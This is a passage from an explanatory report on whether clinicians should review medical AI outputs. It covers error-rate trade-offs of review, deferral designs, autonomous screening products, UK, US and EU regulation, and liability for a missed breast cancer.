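The World Health Organization (WHO) includes human autonomy among its principles for AI in health. Gitau quotes the WHO as requiring that "the final decision should remain with humans". In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not decide by itself. The American College of Physicians also wants to limit AI to a supportive role.

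Supporters of this position argue that people and programs make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. This is true in breast screening, where eight women in the Stockholm trial had cancers that only the second radiologist flagged. The argument is weaker when a doctor checks a language model's diagnosis against the same written notes, because a fact missing from the notes can mislead both.

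Clinicians may also know more about the patient. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives physicians the job of fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Some evidence suggests they do this better than AI. In an earlier study of AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI, with real patients, doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective care plans than AMIE did, according to Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). This is a good reason to involve a clinician when a decision depends on the patient's wishes, such as whether to have a biopsy or which treatment to choose. It is a poor reason to keep a second reader for mammograms, because an NHS reader usually never meets the woman whose mammogram she reads, and the woman's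 wishes don't affect whether the image shows a tumour.

A patient can also ask a doctor to explain a decision and can complain about her. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* points out that software can't bear responsibility. But a signature means little if the radiologist had forty-five seconds for each finding. In October 2026 the AMA released a further framework, for AI that carries out clinical tasks itself. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, much of the responsibility for a rushed review would belong to the hospital that set the pace.

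The October framework is also more open to autonomy than the June policy. Kallur quotes its central principle in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". An AI system could in theory meet that condition.

### The case for letting the AI decide

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors working with or without AI at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and colleagues reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some workflows by 2030.

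epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 37%. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations like these. Newer models have replaced most of those in the studies, so the results may understate what AI can do now, but that doesn't show they would carry over to real patients. Some studies have also found that physicians matched or beat AI, for example in diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation and cases with unusual features, according to Medical Economics.

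Their most important claim is that supervision can make a good system worse. It rests partly on the experiment by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored physicians who had access to it. But those physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4 instead of reviewing its answers, and some may never have seen answers as good as those it gave alone. The trial by Everett and colleagues is better evidence, because its doctors saw the model's analysis and still scored somewhat lower than the model alone. One likely reason is that people often resist algorithmic advice, and experts resist it most, according to epocrates.

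Emanuel and colleagues exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians, so their argument does not support removing people from breast screening. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The AMA has an interest too, since it represents physicians, whose work AI might take over.

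The other argument for replacement is the shortage of staff. It is strongest where patients would otherwise see no clinician, but AI may save less labour than its supporters expect. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites Dhruv Khullar's concern that AI could shorten each task yet increase the total work by finding more abnormalities that need follow-up. Gupta also warns against a system in which Indians who can't afford a doctor get only AI.

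### When does a review do more good than harm?

A reviewer corrects some of an AI system's errors and spoils some of its correct outputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps when

e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct and s is the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. The left side gives the errors that reviewers remove per case, and the right side gives the errors they add.

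If a hypothetical AI system gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who correct 40% of these remove 200 errors. If they also change 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs to wrong ones, they add 285 errors, and the total rises to 585. If they do this to only 1%, they add 95 and the total falls to 395. Even a low rate of mistaken changes can outweigh the corrections, because the system produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

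The condition can also be written as e > s / (c + s). For reviewers who correct 40% of errors (c) and spoil 1% of correct outputs (s), the break-even error rate is about 2.4%. These reviewers would therefore improve the results of a system that is wrong 5% of the time but worsen those of one that is wrong 1% of the time. In practice, they might do even worse with the better system, because its remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

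Review also takes time. At two minutes a case, checking 10,000 cases takes 333 hours. In the favourable example, that review avoids 105 errors, about one for every three hours of work. A hospital might prevent more harm by using those hours elsewhere.

### When one error is worse than another

Suppose the 10,000 cases are mammograms, and the AI's 500 errors are 10 missed cancers and 490 false alarms. Two teams of reviewers each correct 40% of both kinds of error, but they differ in which of the AI's correct outputs they change to incorrect ones.

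| | Team A (spoils 1%) | Team B (spoils 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers found | 4 | 4 |
| Detected cancers wrongly dismissed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms removed | 196 | 196 |
| False alarms added | 90 | 284 |
| Change in all errors | 105 fewer | 85 more |
| Change in missed cancers | 1 more | 3 fewer |
| Change in false alarms | 106 fewer | 88 more |

If all errors cost the same, team A helps and team B does harm. If a missed cancer is as bad as K false alarms, review helps when

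K × (cancers found − cancers dismissed) + (false alarms removed − false alarms added) > 0

So team A helps only if K is below 106, and team B helps only if K is above about 29. With K at 50, both teams help. With K at 200, team A does harm and team B is very useful.

Someone has to choose K, and people will disagree about it. The London arbitrators dismissed about 25 false alarms for every woman with cancer whose flag they overruled. Whether that was worthwhile depends on K and on how many of those cancers a recall would have found.

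### What the pooled studies found

Few studies measure c and s directly, but many experiments have compared people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

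The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was equally accurate at both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
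| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be able to tell when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review, for example, has little basis for overruling a program that classifies it as fake.

Combining people with a superior AI produced worse results than the AI alone, which is how this finding is often summed up, but better results than people alone, by 0.74 standard deviations. A hospital that can't safely run a system unsupervised would therefore gain from giving it to clinicians.

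The experiments are a limited guide to medicine because many used students or online workers, and all used older AI. They also provide little evidence about practice over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the analysis, calls for experiments that test whether people learn to work with AI, including through feedback. Feedback would help in jobs where it comes quickly, but a screening reader may wait three years for it.

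A newer meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, by Liu and colleagues, found much the same. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

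Language models have not changed the pattern so far. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. The model improved their documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%.

It is much less clear whether patients do better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits but usually measured short-term performance on a task. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the *JAMA* piece, the physician Sumant Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. The Kenyan trial is a recent reason for caution, since better diagnoses there did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

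### MIRA and its simulated patients

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which Ferber and colleagues described in *Nature* in June 2026, works inside an isolated copy of an electronic health record system. It questions the patient, orders tests, interprets the results and plans treatment, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that MIRA's average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians. The comparison covered 311 cases, according to Hindustan Times.

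The cases came from real emergency department records, but another AI played the patients, and its answers had to match the notes. This probably made the interviews easier than real ones, because a doctor had already questioned each patient and written down what seemed relevant. The simulated patient could not ramble or mention a symptom that the doctor had failed to ask about.

The physicians also had less information. According to Xing, MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests, which could explain some of its higher accuracy. Its lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Both MIRA and the physicians did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where the gap between them was smallest. Another Sheffield researcher, Midhun Parakkal Unni, notes that the underlying language model may have been trained on published papers about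 the same records.

MIRA's model was already outdated when the study appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, so a newer one might well do better. But comparing MIRA with physicians can't show whether a physician supervising it would correct more errors than she introduced. MIRA's developers don't propose removing physicians. Jakob Kather, who led the team, compares such systems to an aircraft's autopilot in TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) and says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians.

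### Letting the AI pass on the hard cases

A hospital can use deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. This is a middle option between reviewing every case and reviewing none.

Suppose the earlier system, which makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, reports high confidence in 7,000 cases and low confidence in the other 3,000. It makes 70 errors (1%) in the high-confidence group and 430 (14.3%) in the low-confidence group. The reviewers still correct 40% of errors and introduce errors into 1% of correct outputs.

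| | Errors left | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 |
| Review of every case | 395 | 10,000 |
| Review of uncertain cases only | 354 | 3,000 |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases gives the best result because the error rate among the confident cases is below 2.4%, the point at which review corrects as many errors as it adds. Reviewing the confident cases would correct 28 errors and add 69.

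This only works if the system can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Gitau explains that a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, but that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. He gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. If the system reports only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't tell that the two options were almost equally likely, whereas a system that defers would send the cell to her for review.

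Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI cleared cases it was confident were normal, flagged those it was confident were cancer, and left the rest to a radiologist. On German mammograms from sites that had not supplied its training data, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But the combination raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by one point, while the AI decided 63% of cases. The AI was useful despite its lower overall accuracy because it was very accurate on the cases it decided.

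*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a method from Google that can work with an existing diagnostic AI to decide which cases to send to a clinician. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case to learn at which scores the clinician tends to be more reliable than the AI. It then sends future cases with those scores to a clinician. On UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of the five AI products tested.

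Both teams used old cases, so they had to assume that clinicians would read only difficult cases as well as they had read the usual mixture. Later tests in working services have been more cautious. PRAIM used a similar design from the same company as the 2022 study, but radiologists still read every image, as they did in the other European programmes. Even in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, only three experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance, and their combined result, though positive, could be due to chance.

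For decades, laboratories have let machines handle routine tests while technicians check unusual results. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care recalls counting blood cells by hand, which took 30 minutes to an hour and produced many errors. A machine now counts them more accurately, and technicians look under the microscope when it flags something unusual instead of recounting every sample.

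### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before the patient notices. Regular screening can catch the damage in time to prevent blindness, but many patients never make the separate trip to an eye specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this disease in primary care without a specialist's review. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software outputs either a referral to a specialist or an instruction to return for screening in a year.

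The trial behind the decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), tested the software on 819 patients. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. A later randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), shows why it could be worth accepting some missed cases. Every young person offered AI screening during a diabetes appointment completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had an eye examination within six months.

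Success with one product doesn't prove that another is safe. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues compared seven systems on images from 23,724 US veterans and found that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Results were better but still uneven in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), in which Rudnicka and colleagues tested eight systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in England. The systems caught between 84% and 99% of the cases that might need treatment, and at least 95% of the most advanced disease.

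The software also has to handle poor photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses using Google's system in Thai clinics, where it rejected about a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes looked healthy to the nurse. A system that checks only for diabetic damage can also miss glaucoma or a tumour that an eye doctor might have noticed.

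### Reporting normal chest X-rays

In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports an X-ray only when it is highly confident that the image is normal, and leaves the rest to people.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested autonomous reporting software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images for a radiologist, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The original radiologists' reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones. But the software also flagged most of the normal images, clearing only 120 of 429, or about 8% of all the X-rays. Because it also cleared the 10 abnormal images it missed, about one in 13 of its normal reports would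 have been wrong, though only one of those 10 images had critical findings.

A service can automate more reports if it accepts more misses. In a second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues tested another product on 1,961 patients, 730 of whom had unremarkable X-rays. When they set it to catch 99.9% of the remarkable X-rays, it cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. When they set it to catch 98%, it cleared 52.7%. The lower setting cleared about 200 more unremarkable X-rays but missed about 23 more remarkable ones. Both studies used old images, so neither shows what happened to patients after an automated report.

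### Which tasks suit which arrangement?

Autonomy is easier to defend when someone can undo a wrong decision, when errors come to light quickly and when the alternative is poor.

| Task | Can someone undo an error? | When does it usually show? | Alternative to autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting insulin every five minutes | Usually, if the sensor works | Within minutes or hours | The patient adjusts doses by hand |
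| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Often, at the next screen | After a year or more | A specialist, or no screening |
| Reporting a normal chest X-ray | Depends on what the AI missed | When symptoms persist | A radiologist, perhaps after a wait |
| Reading a screening mammogram | Only partly, because the cancer may have grown | After up to three years | Two trained readers |

Breast screening does badly on all of these, so the case for keeping a person is strong even if the AI is as accurate as a human reader. Prescription renewals, as in Utah, need more than one row because an error with a blood thinner has very different consequences from an error with an antihistamine.

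A clinician's review is also more useful when she has information the program lacks, such as an earlier mammogram or a recent blood test.

Narrow tasks suit autonomous AI because developers can test it thoroughly on them. A retinal screening program always receives the same kind of photograph and has only a few possible answers, so a large test set can cover most of the cases it will handle. Diagnosing chest pain is harder to test because the cause could be anything from indigestion to a torn artery, and the patient may not mention the detail that would distinguish one from another.

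The care patients would get without the AI can matter more than the AI's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have diabetic eye disease that needs treatment. A specialist would find 95% of the cases she examined, but only half of the patients go to see her, so she finds 475. Software in their usual clinic finds only 87% of the cases it examines, but 90% of patients use it, so it finds 783. If 95% of patients already saw the specialist, she would find about 900, and replacing her with the same software would miss more disease.

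## What do regulators require, and who answers for an error?

A health service may decide that a program does better than the care patients would otherwise get, but the law limits how the service may use the program and determines who pays when it is wrong. Regulators in the UK, the US and the EU all treat human review as a safeguard. They mostly require or reward designs that let a person check the AI's output, but rarely require evidence that the person would catch its errors.

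### Accepted in the UK, but not yet law

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including software that qualifies as one. In September 2025 it set up an independent body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, to advise it on AI. The Commission (2026) published its recommendations a year later, and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

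Acceptance did not immediately change the law, and the response leaves much of the detail to later work, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

| Subject | What the Commission recommended | What the MHRA has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | New models start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation | To explore it |
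| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring in real use | Stronger surveillance and clearer evidence requirements |
| Updates to the AI | Manufacturers agree the limits of future changes in advance | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
| Incident reporting | A better reporting scheme and public safety information | To strengthen the culture of safety and reporting |
| Contracts | Manufacturers and hospitals write down who handles which risks | A working group on responsibilities |

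The MHRA plans to publish a detailed timetable by spring 2027 and to consult by then on which software counts as a medical device. Parliament also has to act on some of this. The government's Health Bill would let ministers create a licensing system for devices, including AI, but Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) notes that the bill leaves the details to later regulations.

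Manufacturers currently self-register many AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk class. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's view that regulators therefore know little about the risks of these products, and that some may need more than self-registration. Under recent MHRA guidance, software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes is not a medical device, because a clinician will review its output. A summary that leaves out an allergy could still harm a patient if the clinician signs it without noticing the omission.

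### Learner plates for AI

The Commission compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in the UK. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) explains that hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, which the regulator would relax once the model had proved safe in practice. Minutes of a Commission meeting, reported in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, apply the same idea to AI that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Like junior doctors, such systems would have to demonstrate capability over time before taking on more complex work.

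Results from the supervised stage reflect the combined performance of the AI and its supervisor. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong and clinicians catch 80 of the errors. The other 20 reach patients, a rate of 0.2%. If the regulator then removes the supervision, the rate rises to 1%, five times the rate during the supervised stage. To make a sound decision, the regulator needs to know how often clinicians stepped in and whether they were right to do so, as well as how many patients were harmed.

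Clinicians and patients can report faulty devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. Better publicity would help with errors that people notice, but a radiologist who overlooks the same tumour as the program doesn't know there is anything to report. A radiologist who corrects the program may not consider it an incident because nobody was hurt. Such corrections are some of the best available evidence of whether review works, so services should record them.

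### What clinicians and patients asked for

The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Mondaq reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may overstate how dissatisfied clinicians and patients are in general.

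In workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI at all, according to the MHRA's summary. These two wishes are usually compatible, but they conflict when reviewers introduce more errors than they fix, as can happen with a very accurate program. A regulator would then have to choose between a more accurate service and one with human oversight. Which one the public preferred might depend on how clearly someone explained the trade-off.

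### The US test for decision support

In the US, human review can take a product out of device regulation altogether. The 2016 statute exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
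3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, even if it explains its results well. Software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's notes may meet all four. In its January 2026 revision of the guidance, the FDA also relaxed its policy on software that offers a single recommendation. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

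The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, which is why it still regulates stroke and sepsis alarms. This is the most sensible part of its test, because it accounts for how much time a reviewer has. But the FDA judges urgency by the kind of decision, and doctors can be rushed even when a decision isn't urgent. If a clinic gives its doctors 30 seconds to approve each recommendation about long-term treatment, the software may remain exempt, because the test depends on what the developer intended.

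The fourth condition gives developers a good reason to explain their recommendations. It doesn't require them to show that doctors read the explanations, or that reading them helps. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations gave little protection against a biased model. The FDA also doesn't examine exempt products before sale, so the agency is unlikely to find out if doctors stop checking the recommendations.

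For products that the FDA does regulate, the evidence is sometimes better. Developers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans commonly test it by having clinicians read the same cases with and without it. Such a study measures how well the clinician and the software do together, which is closer to proof that review works. But participants usually read old cases in a quiet session, and far more of those cases show disease than on a normal day's list.

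US device law doesn't require a clinician to review an AI system's output. The FDA let LumineticsCore screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review because a trial had shown how accurate it was. State law may still reserve the decision for a licensed professional, so Utah had to waive some of its prescribing rules for Doctronic.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

EU law comes closest to requiring human oversight directly. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs an independent assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

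- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which sets out the oversight requirements, requires a clinician to approve every case. Oversight must match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so a program that decides alone could comply if a trained person monitored it and could halt it.

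How much the article demands depends on how strictly regulators read the word "effectively". On a strict reading, a developer would have to show that the people overseeing its product do catch errors, while on a loose one, a warning in the manual, a training course and a stop button might be enough. The clause on automation bias supports the looser reading because it concerns awareness. Training had taught the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial that AI makes errors, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

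Hospitals won't learn soon which reading prevails. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. Arnold & Porter report that the trade body MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with older rule-based software.

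| | Must a person be involved? | Must anyone show that her review works? |
|---|---|---|
| UK device law today | No general rule | No specific requirement |
| UK recommendations | Oversight is a condition of public support | Possibly, through staged authorisation and monitoring |
| US exempt software | Yes, a professional must be able to review the basis | No |
| US regulated devices | Not always | Sometimes, in a study before sale |
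| EU Article 14, from August 2028 | Yes, but not for every case | Depends on the meaning of "effectively" |

The UK could still set the most demanding rules, because it hasn't written them yet. None of the MHRA's ten priorities is a standard for how many errors reviewers should catch, but the agency plans guidance on usability and human factors (how people behave when they use a device) and could include one there.

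### One missed cancer

Suppose an NHS service has replaced its second reader with AI. The remaining human reader and the AI both clear a woman's mammogram. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and specialists can see the tumour on the old image. The service then discovers that the AI's flag rate on that mammography machine had halved after a software update two months before her mammogram, and that nobody had investigated.

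She can't sue the AI because it has no legal personality in England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed this. Mondaq wrote after the June findings that the taskforce would shortly publish a full statement on liability for AI harms. Until courts decide cases like this one, lawyers have to apply the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

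The reader answers for her own reading. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of her peers would have accepted it, so she isn't negligent merely because specialists who know where to look can see the tumour. The AI's agreement wouldn't excuse a careless reading. In EDITH's second-reader group, the AI couldn't have influenced her because she reads the images first. In the triage group, she could argue that a low score reassured her, but a court might reply that the service employed her to form her own opinion.

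The woman would normally claim against the NHS trust that runs the service, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. The trust is also liable for its own failures. Here it overlooked a sudden halving of the flag rate, and it may have given readers too little time. Overlooking the halving is probably her strongest claim, since the drop was obvious and the flag rate is easy to check. The trust would be even harder to defend if the developer had told it to recalibrate after such an update.

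The developer may be liable if it knew that updates could shift the program's scores and gave no warning. An injured patient could also argue that the program was defective, and would then not have to prove carelessness. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it is unsettled whether software sold by itself is a product. A new EU directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also allows courts to presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

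A contract between the trust and the developer can settle which of them bears the cost. The Commission wants contracts to set out each side's duties so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". But such a contract won't help a patient who can't prove her case. The Commission also recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring health organisations together to make sure patients can get redress.

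### Why the woman may still lose

Even if everyone admits fault, a patient has to show that the delay probably made her outcome worse. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor dismissed a cancerous lump under a man's arm as harmless, and the delay in treatment reduced his estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, and the court would not compensate him for the lost chance alone.

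This rule matters more when one program makes the same mistake on many patients. Suppose a fault delays treatment for 100 people with advanced cancer and lowers each person's chance of survival from 45% to 35%. About ten more would die. Yet each family would get the same answer as Mr Gregg, that the patient would probably have died anyway, so the developer and hospital might pay nothing. Compensation claims are therefore a poor substitute for monitoring, which could detect the ten deaths as a group.

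Liability may also push clinicians towards agreeing with the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), members of the public judged a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too.

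A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept any flag she is unsure about. But the London arbitrators were right about most of the flags they dismissed. If fear of a lawsuit had led them to accept those flags, thousands of healthy women would have had needless tests. The radiologist also has less reason to fear a lawsuit over a cancer that she and the AI both miss, which a second human reader might have found.

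### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to get the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

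One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators reasonably took the light to mean the valve was closed, and early accounts blamed them for what followed.

The radiologist with forty-five seconds for each finding is in a similar position. Her hospital chose the pace and the developer chose the threshold, but her name is on the report. In the NHS she is unlikely to pay compensation herself, so the argument applies more to her career and reputation. She may face an inquiry by her hospital or her professional regulator, while the people who set the schedule do not. American doctors are more exposed to compensation claims, because many are independent contractors whom patients sue directly.

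The technology trade body techUK told the Commission that fragmented liability creates "a pervasive fear environment". Companies that sell AI would benefit if clinicians worried less about using it, but the Commission also cautioned in its findings against "excessive fear among clinicians or provider organisations". Fear can make doctors avoid a useful program or order tests mainly to protect themselves.

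A criticism published in *The Lancet* in 2026 goes further and describes the "human in the loop", the person who must approve or can override an AI system's output, as symbolic reassurance that comforts patients and regulators whether or not that person can catch a mistake. The evidence on breast screening supports only part of this view, because the same person can be an effective check on one kind of error and close to symbolic for another. After seeing the AI's output, the Nottingham readers overlooked most of the cancers it had missed, so a service could not have relied on them to find those cancers. But London's arbitrators prevented thousands of false alarms from becoming recalls.

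Defenders of human review reply that a clinician who expects to explain a missed cancer will look more carefully than one who can blame the software. They add that if nobody is personally accountable for individual decisions, a hospital may tolerate carelessness for years.

An older experiment gives this some support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias. They were not doctors and did not risk a lawsuit, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

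The result also suggests that what people have to justify matters. A hospital that questions radiologists about slow reports but never about wrong ones makes them accountable for speed. To make accountability useful, the hospital would have to give them time to check and make the manager who sets the number of findings per hour answer for it.
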